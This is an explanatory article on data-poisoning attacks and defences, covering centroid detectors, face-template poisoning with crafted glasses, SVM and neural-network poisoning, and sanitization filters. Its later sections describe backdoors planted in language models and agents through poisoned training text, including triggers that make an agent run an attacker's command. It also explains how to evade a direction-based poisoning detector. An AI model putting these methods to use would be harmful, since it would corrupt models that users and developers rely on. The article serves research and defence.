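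The system could avoid much of this guesswork by asking for separate proof of identity before it learns from an image. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Windows Hello, which asks users for their PIN or password before it updates a template. Users lose the convenience of automatic updating, but an impostor with printed faces would also need the victim's PIN or password.

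## How much of the attack survives when the attacker knows less?

In the 2012 face experiment, the impostor knew the victim's exact template, both thresholds and the update rule. A real impostor would have to estimate them. If an estimate is wrong, the system may reject a fake, which leaves the centroid where it was, or accept one that moves the centroid less than it could have or in the wrong direction.

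### Estimating the centroid

An attacker who can't see the centroid can average similar data instead. Let s be the typical distance of a single point from the mean. The attacker's average of m points and the detector's average of n points then typically differ by

s √(1/n + 1/m)

With 1,000 web requests on each side, the error is about 0.045s. A detector that rarely raises false alarms normally has a radius of at least s, so the error is less than a twentieth of the radius. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the attack direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, an attack point can still go about 0.999 of a radius towards the target without leaving the ball. Kloft and Laskov's assumption that an attacker can learn the centroid closely enough by listening to traffic looks right for web requests.

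The attack is much harder against face recognition. If the template averages ten images and the impostor estimates it from one photograph of the victim, the typical error is 1.05s. The attack can start only if that photograph lies inside the update ball, and the 2012 system was so strict that most templates never changed in normal use. A randomly chosen photograph of the victim would therefore usually have failed.

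More photographs help the attacker, and averaging ten would reduce the error to 0.45s. In Russu's example, three photographs of a victim scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56 against the stored templates, while a face computed to resemble all three scored 0.63.

An attacker may also be able to recover the template. If the system reveals its matching score, the attacker can alter an image slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Shahreza (2023), in *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face*, reconstructed three-dimensional faces from stored templates. But someone who can reconstruct the victim's face may be able to use it to log in without poisoning anything.

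Not knowing the template matters most at the start. If the system averages the latest n images and the victim doesn't log in during the attack, n accepted fakes replace all the original images. The attacker then knows where the template is, apart from camera noise, because they made every image being averaged.

### Thresholds, update rule and features

An attacker who overestimates the radius and places points at the estimated edge has every point rejected. Underestimating is safer, because an estimate that is a tenth too low requires only about 11% more points under average-out. The attacker could find the radius by trial and error, but the failed trials may attract attention. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Face ID asks for a PIN after five failed attempts.

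The attack is harder when the system uses a separate, stricter threshold for updating the template, because the impostor can see that a fake was accepted but not whether it changed the template. Lovisotto and colleagues report that current systems generally use the same threshold for acceptance and updates, so the impostor can tell that an accepted fake has also changed the template.

The update rule matters because the attacker has to calculate where the unseen centroid is after each fake. Suppose the template starts with ten images. An attacker who expects average-out thinks the first fake moves the template by a tenth of an update radius. If the system actually keeps every image, the template moves by only an eleventh, and the second fake lands just outside the ball. The opposite mistake does the attacker little harm, because the system still accepts every fake and the attacker needs 12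 instead of ten to move the template one radius.

Wrong features can send the centroid in the wrong direction. If it moves in a straight line at an angle φ to the direction of a target at distance L, it never gets closer to the target than L sin φ. The detector accepts points within a radius r of the centroid, so the attack can still succeed if sin φ ≤ r/L. For a web exploit 1.18 radii from the centroid, the direction can be off by up to 58 degrees. For a face three radii away, the limit is 19 degrees. Wrong features also make it hard to predict which points the system will accept, which was the main obstacle with neural networks.

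### The 2013 study

In a 2013 study, Biggio and colleagues extended the face attack to systems with several templates per person and to different matchers, the rules that turn a comparison of faces into a score. They also tested a limited-knowledge attack. According to Roli and colleagues, the impostor in this attack doesn't know the victim's template but has an image, perhaps from a social network, that is similar enough to pass the update threshold. According to Russu, the impostor still knows the features, the matching and update algorithms, and both thresholds.

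The two accounts illustrate the results with a template that averages five images. The sequence of fakes ends after nine with perfect knowledge and after 14 with limited knowledge, and Russu describes the acceptance rates of the two attacks as similar. The five extra fakes would be just enough to fill the template with copies of the known photograph before the attacker starts to move it, although this may be a coincidence.

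According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the attacker with limited knowledge in the 2013 study had whichever test image of the victim lay closest to the template. An impostor with a few photographs from the internet couldn't choose an image that way, and might have none good enough to start the attack. The comparison shows that an attacker with a good estimate of the template needs more fakes than one with perfect knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker would have such an estimate.

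### Poisoning deep face recognition

In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked a system built on the FaceNet network by adding a single crafted image to its training data. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that this attacker knew the template and could manipulate the image digitally. In *Biometric Backdoors*, their own attacker had to work through the camera and had only one photograph of the victim, which the system would accept but which wasn't part of the template.

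The impostor wears glasses with coloured frames. In the first version of the attack, the impostor knows the neural network, the classifier and the update rule. A program uses many photographs of the impostor to adjust the colours of the frames so that the network places the wearer closer and closer to the victim, and it saves the intermediate designs. The impostor first wears a design that makes the system accept them as the victim, then switches to weaker ones as the accepted region grows, until the system accepts their bare face.

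The impostor first practises on other people to estimate which designs the system would accept. Lovisotto and colleagues used ten pairs of people, recording how strong a design had to be and how close it had to come to the known photograph. The estimate works because the networks separate different people by similar distances. When the impostor relied on this estimate, the system accepted 79% to 83% of the fakes, depending on the network.

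They simulated the attack on 1,000 impostor-victim pairs with three networks, adding the glasses to photographs digitally. The system started with ten images of the victim and kept every image it accepted. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted more than half of the photographs of the impostor without glasses.

| How the system judges a face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
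|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the person's images | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The ranges cover the three networks, with all stored images weighted equally. When newer images had more weight, the success rate after ten attempts ranged from 71% to 100%.

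The attack is much faster when the system compares a face with the nearest stored image instead of the centroid. A fake on the edge of the accepted region becomes the centre of a new ball, which extends the region by a full radius. The first fake added to a centroid of ten images moves it by an eleventh of a radius. If the target is half a radius beyond the edge, the attacker needs one fake under the nearest-image rule and seven under the centroid rule. Roli and colleagues suggested storing several templates so that poisoning wouldn't lock the victim out. But if matching any one template is enough, storing several also makes it easier for the impostor to get in.

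The victims in these simulations could log in almost as often after the attack as before. Lovisotto and colleagues report that the system in the 2013 study rejected victims more than 40% of the time after five fakes and more than 90% after ten. They attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of enrolled images and to keeping the old ones.

The attack worked much less well when the impostor designed the glasses on a substitute network. Success after ten attempts averaged about 14%, compared with 90% when the networks matched. In 85% of the pairs, the program never produced glasses that the system accepted. Only 2% failed because ten accepted fakes weren't enough. Knowing the network's architecture without its exact parameters helped little. Glasses designed on one version of FaceNet succeeded in 22% to 27% of pairs against a version trained on different photographs, and in only 9%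 to 14% when the two versions were swapped.

Even the attacker with a substitute network had some access to the real system, because Lovisotto and colleagues always used that system to calibrate the attacker's estimate of what it would accept. An impostor might do this calibration by buying the same device and practising on it. Without the calibration, the success rate would probably be lower still. However, they didn't use methods designed to make such attacks transfer better between networks, which might have raised it.

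### Watching the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues also built a detector based on the fact that poisoned images all lie in roughly the same direction from the victim's centroid c. For two consecutive updates xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, it calculates

cos θ = (xᵢ − c) · (xᵢ₊₁ − c) / (‖xᵢ − c‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁ − c‖)

This value is 1 if the images lie in the same direction from c and 0 if their directions are at right angles. If it is above a threshold, the system removes the suspicious images from the template.

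To set the threshold, they compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They measured performance by the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses poisoned pairs at the same rate as it wrongly flags genuine ones. This rate was around 7% for most kinds of change and about 14% for glasses, and somewhat lower for one of the networks. The detector caught more than 99% of simulated attacks on the centroid at the second fake, when the system still accepted the impostor's bare face less than 6% of the time.

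A false alarm does fairly little harm here, since the system only loses some genuine updates. But someone who has started wearing glasses could lose roughly one update in seven, just when their template needs to change.

Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could place fakes alternately on either side of the attack direction, each at an angle θ to it. The sideways movements largely cancel, and each fake makes cos θ times the usual progress. If the detector flags cosines above τ, the attacker needs cos 2θ ≤ τ, so the best available progress is

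cos θ = √((1 + τ)/2)

Under average-out, a threshold of 0.5 would increase the number of fakes the attacker needs by about 15%, and a threshold of 0 would increase it by 41%. Comparing each update with many earlier ones would increase it further. Ten fakes in mutually perpendicular directions would make only about a third of the usual progress.

Glasses may not give an impostor enough control to do this, but waiting for the victim to log in between fakes could be easier, and a colleague who shares the victim's office could probably do so. The detector compares only consecutive updates, so it would compare each poisoned image only with genuine ones. The genuine images would also pull the centroid back slightly.

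The detector also can't stop an attack that succeeds with one fake, as many did against the nearest-image rule. It might still detect the impostor later, because the system adds the impostor's bare face to the template after each login, and two such updates in a row would point in the same direction.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?* (2022) concludes that machine learning is not yet secure against poisoning, and notes that researchers have designed few attacks to defeat specific defences. The limits of those defences are therefore poorly known, and the 99% detection rate applies only to an impostor who does not try to evade the detector.

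### Is perfect knowledge a fair test?

Critics say that assuming perfect knowledge exaggerates the threat. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they wouldn't usually have.

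*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument about network intrusion detectors. Many evasion attacks use a model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, but the paper argues that real attackers can't see those gradients and that outsiders can't readily query the detectors. This objection applies less to centroid poisoning, which needs only a good estimate of an average and no gradients.

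Cinà and colleagues also object to experiments that let the attacker control almost all the training data. They raise a second problem with experiments that measure success only on the exact test inputs the attacker prepared for, since the attack might fail if those inputs changed slightly. *Biometric Backdoors* avoids the second problem by testing many photographs of each impostor.

Defenders of the perfect-knowledge assumption cite Kerckhoffs's principle and point out that secrets leak. Roli and colleagues add that designers should justify any secrets they rely on. This is especially important in face recognition, because an operator can change a leaked threshold or replace a network, but the victim can't change their face.

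Some systems also contain public parts. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes this point about language models that look up documents before answering, since anyone can download some of the programs that find the documents. The same is true of face-recognition systems built on a public network. An attacker who identifies the network can use it directly, so the 90% success rate is more relevant than the 14%.

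*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers guarantees against poisoning, so it assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters at every step of training.

Secrecy can still be a legitimate defence if the secret works like a cryptographic key. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares an attacker who sees the training data before adding to it with one who knows only the distribution it comes from. Both attack LASSO, a method that selects relevant features by giving the others a weight of zero. The paper proves that, for some distributions, the attacker who sees the data is strictly stronger. In some of the experiments, knowing 20% of the data gave little advantage over knowing none of it.

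This kind of secrecy does little to protect a centroid of many points, because it is easy to estimate, but it may help more with a face template built from a few images.

Recent experiments give different results for how much missing knowledge hurts an attacker, partly because the attacker lacks different information in each. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tests an attacker who knows the training data and the model, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. The model predicts a number rather than a class. The attack still got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

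Perfect knowledge doesn't guarantee success, either. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker had full knowledge of the training data and method and changed 1% of the training images. The attacks tried to make the classifiers give each of 100 pictures of planes each of nine wrong labels, and succeeded 79% of the time on average. About 59% of the combinations of picture and label worked in every trial, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The average success rate for face templates can therefore hide people who are very easy or very hard to impersonate.

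Newer work on face recognition covers backdoors in the networks themselves. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested complete systems with separate networks for finding a face, checking that it is live and turning it into an embedding. An earlier attack on the embedding network required control over its training, but they showed that poisoned training data is enough. They added a pattern to 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single identity. In tests of the embedding network alone, different people who wore the pattern matched each other up to 100% of the time.

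The best of these attacks succeeded 71% of the time in one complete system, because the earlier stages stopped some of the faces. The liveness check let through only about 20% of faces with a small patch. But *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes a backdoor for that check too, and Le Roux and colleagues poisoned liveness checks to accept up to 100% of fake faces with the pattern. This would let an impostor use printed faces again, including a print of the victim.

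These attackers need less knowledge of the finished system than the template attacker but much more access. They must poison a substantial share of a network's training data, and the attack on embeddings also needs an accomplice who enrols while wearing the pattern. When Le Roux and colleagues tried to match ordinary users without an accomplice, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

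## Can the same attacker move the boundary of a support vector machine or a neural network?

A point added at p moves the centroid c of n other points by (p − c)/(n + 1), however those points are arranged around c. This rule made it possible to calculate the attacks on web detectors and face templates in advance. Most classifiers have no such rule. They are trained by searching for the settings that give the smallest error on the training data, and how each added point changes the result depends on all the other points. An attacker with perfect knowledge can still move the boundary, but choosing the best point takes far more work.

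### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let w stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let L(D, w) be the model's loss on a dataset D, which grows as its answers get worse. The victim trains on the clean data D_tr together with the attacker's points D_p, and arrives at

w*(D_p) = the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

The attacker wants the trained model to do badly on new data. A held-out set D_val, which the victim doesn't train on, stands in for that new data, so the attacker looks for

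the D_p that maximises L(D_val, w*(D_p))

within whatever limits apply to the number and position of the points. The victim's problem sits inside the attacker's, because the attacker can't judge a set of points without knowing which model they would produce. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. An attacker who only wants one particular point misclassified can put that point in place of the held-out set.

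The centroid fits this scheme too, because it is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances to the training data. But the solution is a formula, the average of the data, and substituting it into the attacker's problem removes the inner level.

### What a support vector machine does

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. Training minimises

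½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the label of the training point xᵢ. The terms in the sum are the *hinge loss*. It is zero for points well inside their own side, and it grows steadily as a point approaches the boundary and crosses it. The strip where f lies between −1 and +1 is the margin. The first term favours a wide margin, and the constant C sets how heavily errors on the training data count against it.

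The solution always has the form w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C. A point's position determines its weight:

- reserve points, which lie outside the margin on the correct side, have weight 0;
- margin support vectors, which lie exactly on the edge of the margin, have weights between 0 and C;
- error support vectors, which lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, have weight C.

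The weights of the two classes must add up to the same total, so w points from a weighted centroid of one class to a weighted centroid of the other. The boundary is perpendicular to the line between them, as in a nearest-centroid classifier. But these centroids leave out every reserve point, and the weights depend on the whole training set.

In the earlier example with one feature, ten genuine A points at −20 moved the nearest-centroid boundary from 5 to 4.09. In an SVM, they would be reserve points and would normally have no effect. The points that move an SVM's boundary are mislabelled or close to it.

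### The attack of 2012

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to search for a damaging point. Their attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis. The attacker also chooses the label of the added point and keeps it fixed while moving the point itself:

1. Copy a point from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
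2. Train the SVM with this point included and measure the hinge loss on the held-out data. The loss is easier to follow than the error rate, which changes only when a test point crosses the boundary.
3. Calculate how the trained SVM would respond to a tiny movement of the attack point.
4. From this, calculate the gradient, the direction of movement that raises the held-out loss fastest.
5. Move the point a small fixed distance in that direction, update the SVM and repeat until the loss stops rising.

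The third step avoids retraining the SVM for every possible movement. If the attack point moves only slightly, every training point stays in its group. The margin support vectors must stay on the edge of the margin, and the two classes' weights must still have equal totals. These conditions give one linear equation for each margin support vector, plus one for the totals. The unknowns are the changes in those vectors' weights and in b, so there are as many unknowns as equations.

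Suppose an SVM has one feature and C = 1. If the rightmost A point is at 3 and the leftmost B point is at 7, the boundary is at 5. The attacker adds a point at 4 with the label A. This point and the B point at 7 are now the margin support vectors, so f must equal −1 at 4 and +1 at 7, which puts the boundary at 5.5. Moving the attack point to 4.2 moves the boundary to 5.6. The boundary continues to move half as far as the attack point until that point reaches about 5.6. At that position, both points' weights reach their upper limit C, the points change groups and the equations no longer hold, so the attacker must take small steps.

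The starting point also matters, because a point too deep on the side that matches its new label becomes a reserve point with weight 0, and small movements then have no effect. Even from a good start, the search may stop at a local peak, where every small movement lowers the loss but a distant position would give a higher one.

With a linear SVM, the damage can keep growing as the mislabelled point moves away. Although C limits the point's weight, the point's contribution to w is that weight times its position. Biggio and colleagues therefore confined the point to a box, for much the same reason that a limit is needed with a centroid.

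The method also works with kernel functions, and it searches among actual inputs instead of in the transformed space that Kloft and Laskov had to use. This gives the attacker a usable picture when the inputs are images, but for spam or malware the attacker still has to find a real message or program with the chosen feature values.

### One mislabelled digit

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images, used 500 held-out images to guide the attack, and tested the poisoned SVM on all of MNIST's roughly 2,000 test images of the two digits.

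In the runs shown in detail, a single attack image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image raised the error much less. The search also changed the images in recognisable ways. A 7 labelled "1" lost the slant of its lower stroke and came to resemble a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder.

The average error rose steadily as Biggio and colleagues increased the share of attack images in the data. The results varied a lot from one random draw of images to the next, which they attributed to the small datasets.

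Small datasets probably also made the attack look stronger than it is. A hundred images with 784 pixels each only loosely determine the boundary, so one point can move it a long way. Lu and colleagues later ran this attack and another on 1s and 7s, always with three poisoned images for every hundred clean ones, and both became less effective as the training set grew.

The attack also requires control of the labels, which Biggio and colleagues considered an important practical limitation.

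### Is the two-level problem necessary?

Following the gradient is slow, because the attacker has to update the victim's model after every small step of every point. *The Hammer and the Nut* asks whether a linear classifier (the nut) really requires such a heavy tool (the hammer). To place a mislabelled point x_p in the densest part of the attacked class, Cinà and colleagues maximise

the average of exp(−‖x_p − x‖² / h)

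over held-out examples x of that class, where h sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. The victim's model doesn't appear in this formula, so the attacker never has to train it. Because each poisoned image is a weighted sum of real ones, the search adjusts only the weights, and for MNIST 15 of them were enough in place of 784 pixels.

They compared this shortcut with two-level attacks on SVMs and on logistic regression, another linear classifier with a smoother loss. The images came from pairs of MNIST digits and pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table gives the time needed to make 100 poisoned digits or 75 poisoned photographs. Each set made up 20% of the resulting training data.

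| Victim | Two-level attack | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 123–168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits | 261–460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, photographs | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 1.8–4.9 hours | 7–9 seconds |

The shortcut did as much damage as the two-level attacks, and more in some tests with a large C, even though the two methods can put their points in quite different places. In a two-dimensional example, the two-level attack puts its point in a far corner of the permitted region, while the shortcut puts it in the middle of the attacked class. Cinà and colleagues explain that mislabelled points in a dense region stop any flat boundary from separating the classes.

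The shortcut works less well against a nearest-centroid classifier, where the damage depends on how far away the poisoned points are. In the one-feature example, ten falsely labelled points moved the boundary twice as far when placed at the end of the permitted range as when placed in the middle of class B.

An attacker who can supply a fifth of the data therefore doesn't need to solve the two-level optimization problem to poison a linear classifier. The tests used only 300 or 400 clean training images, and Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers for later work.

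### When a linear classifier resists

How much damage even the best known attack does depends heavily on the data. Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along w, the direction at right angles to the boundary of the model trained on clean data:

Sep = |w · (c₊ − c₋)|

SD = the standard deviation of w · x within the classes

Size = the largest w · x minus the smallest, over all points the attacker may add

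Here c₊ and c₋ are the centroids of the two classes. Dividing Sep by the length of w gives the distance between the centroids measured perpendicular to the boundary. In a nearest-centroid classifier, w is parallel to the line between the centroids, so this is the full distance between them. Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size, which don't depend on the length of w. Sep/SD is high when the classes are compact and far apart, and Sep/Size is high when the range of permitted points is small.

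They attacked linear SVMs with a poisoning ratio of 3% and recorded the strongest result from several attacks:

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
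| Enron emails | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier's error without an attack is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to poisoning. The classifier for the Adult data makes many mistakes without an attack but resists poisoning fairly well. Removing the borderline emails from the Enron data makes that classifier almost perfect without an attack, but it remains just as vulnerable.

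The centroid formulas show why Sep/Size matters. Suppose the two classes are equal in size and an attacker adds 3% more training points, all with the same label. Those points make up about 5.7% of that class, so they move its centroid by at most 0.057 times the permitted range. For the digits 1 and 7, this is a quarter of the distance to the other centroid. For the Enron emails, it is several times that distance, so the attacker could push one centroid far past the other. An SVM doesn't follow these formulas exactly, but its limits are similar to those of the centroid classifier.

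Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error after the best possible attack with a poisoning ratio ε:

error ≤ clean loss + ε × (the largest loss of any permitted point)

Both losses on the right belong to the model trained on clean data. Training picks the model with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same data, which is at most the right-hand side. The poisoned model's error on clean data can't exceed its loss there, because every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1. A compact, well-separated dataset keeps the first term small, and a narrow permitted range keeps the second small. When the range is wide, the limit can exceed 100%, in which case it gives the operator no information.

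Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from different neural networks. With better features, the classes were further apart relative to their spread and to the permitted range, and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. These networks had learned from clean data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the attacker poisons the network as well.

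### Why neural networks are harder to poison

The last layer of a neural network usually works like a linear classifier, but the earlier layers learn the features it uses, so the attacker has to anticipate how those features will change. The training problem also has many local solutions, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting values. Following the 2012 method exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

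Lu and colleagues approximated this calculation and trained a second network to produce all the poisoned images at once. With a poisoning ratio of 3%, their attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, from 99.1% to 98.0% on MNIST. The attack took 75 hours of computing. An older method that makes poisoned images one at a time took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Changing labels by a fixed rule took no time and lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

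The same researchers then asked whether networks resist poisoning or the attacks were simply too weak. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first overwrote a network's parameters directly to find a damaged version, and then looked for poisoned data that would make training produce it. Training settles where the gradient of the total loss is zero. If g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned points at the damaged parameters, the attacker therefore needs

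g_clean + ε g_poison = 0

The poisoned points have to cancel the clean data's pull away from the damaged model. With squared error, a single point can pull as hard as the attacker likes if it lies far enough away, so any ratio above zero will do. A centroid with no limit on distance is the simplest case. With the losses that classifiers normally use, the pull of each point in the necessary direction has a maximum. For logistic regression with two classes, the attacker needs at least

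ε ≥ (w · g_clean) / 0.28

and below this threshold no choice of points can produce the damaged model w. For neural networks the same reasoning gives a minimum ratio, though reaching it doesn't guarantee success.

The new attack did much more damage than the one from 2022. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Victim | 2022 attack, ε = 3% | 2023 attack, ε = 3% | 2023 attack, ε = 10% | 2023 attack, ε = 100% |
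|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, a deeper network, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

The older attacks had therefore made networks look safer than they were. But the 2023 attack could give pixels values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned data to that range, the accuracy loss at 3% poisoning fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the small network and by about half for logistic regression. The estimated threshold for fully reproducing the damaged version of the small network, whose accuracy was 24.8 points lower, was 98%, or nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones.

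Recent work hasn't changed this conclusion much. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that crafted samples lowered a network's accuracy on MNIST by about nine points in most of its tests. Changing only the order of the training images lowered it by less than two points.

### Backdoors leave the accuracy alone

An attacker who wants a backdoor has a much easier task, because the model only has to err when a secret trigger appears. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors and label flipping on the same classifiers and found that label flipping visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors usually had success rates near 100%, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. At a poisoning rate of 20%, even a linear SVM assigned the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of clothing images with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images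 fell by only 3.3 points.

Models that learn their own features seem to pick up backdoors more easily. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a simple feature-learning model with a linear one. On artificial data with 1% poison and a strong trigger, the backdoor worked 70% of the time in the feature-learning model and 33% in the linear model. The poison did not affect either model's accuracy on clean data.

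Language models learn from text that their developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be well over 100,000 documents, so the attack looked less practical as models grew.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

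The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. The backdoors also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had trained on.

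Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught one model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

### Why the share matters for one goal and the number for another

Every clean point counts toward the centroid's average, so an attacker facing twenty times as many clean points needs twenty times as many attack points to produce the same shift in one round of training. When innocent traffic arrives steadily, the attacker's share of the traffic limits how far the centroid can move. An attacker who wants to lower a classifier's overall accuracy has a similar problem, since the poisoned points must cancel what the classifier learns about the same inputs from clean examples.

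A backdoor affects inputs that the clean data hardly covers. Suppose an SVM has one extra feature, which is 0 in all the clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. Clean points contribute nothing to this feature's weight, so the weight is the sum of αᵢ yᵢ over the poisoned points. With C = 1, three poisoned points can give the trigger a weight of −3, however many clean points there are. That is enough to change the label of an input that scored +2.

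The same three points would do almost nothing to a nearest-centroid classifier with a million clean points, because it would average the trigger feature over the whole class. So the result depends on the learner as well as the attacker's goal. An SVM with a spare feature or a neural network can store an exception separately from the rule, but a centroid can't.

This probably explains much of the language-model result, although Souly and colleagues didn't test it. They suggest that larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution by clean text. However, continued training on clean text alone gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

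Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Anthropic cautioned in its account of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page is included could make that page longer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an AI agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the initial training text, and the backdoor survived all the later training on clean data that turned the models into agents. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. For the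 smallest model (600 million parameters), the figures were 13% and 2%.

This backdoor seems to need far more than 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplied about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 with the less effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, down from 20% in a comparable run at the 0.1% rate. They kept the amount of training text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters for a behaviour this complex.

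## Do filters that discard points far from a centroid stop poisoning?

An operator who expects poisoning can remove suspicious points before training, which researchers call sanitization. The simplest filters, like the centroid detector, use distance from a centroid, and they discard training points that lie far from the centroid of their labelled class. These filters work well against attackers who ignore them, but an attacker who knows the filter can choose points that pass it and, with enough poison, can also move the centroids the filter uses.

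### Spheres and slabs

Let μ be the centroid of the class that a point's label names, and μ′ the centroid of the other class. The *sphere filter* keeps a point x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

The *slab filter* keeps it if

|(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

Dividing the left side by the distance between the centroids gives the distance from x to μ, measured along the line through both centroids. The permitted region is a flat slice of space at right angles to that line. Operators usually set r and s so that the filter removes a chosen fraction of each class, such as 5% or 30%.

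Each filter catches poisoned points that the other misses. Suppose the data has 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Clean points lie about √100 = 10 from their centroid, so the sphere needs a radius of at least 10. If the other class's centroid is only 6 away, a mislabelled point can lie well beyond it and still be inside the sphere. But along the line between the centroids, about 95% of clean points lie within 2 of their own centroid, so a slab extending 2 on either side of that centroid rejects the mislabelled point. The slab doesn't limit distance in any other direction. In the earlier example of tilting a boundary, the poisoned points at (0, 20) had a slab distance of zero, so only a sphere would have caught them.

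Both formulas need the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish an *oracle* filter, which knows the true centroids, from a filter that estimates them from the data it filters. Nobody has an oracle filter in practice, but it is useful for testing how vulnerable a dataset is. If an attacker can poison a dataset despite an oracle filter, the dataset is probably very vulnerable with a real one.

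### Finding the worst attack that passes

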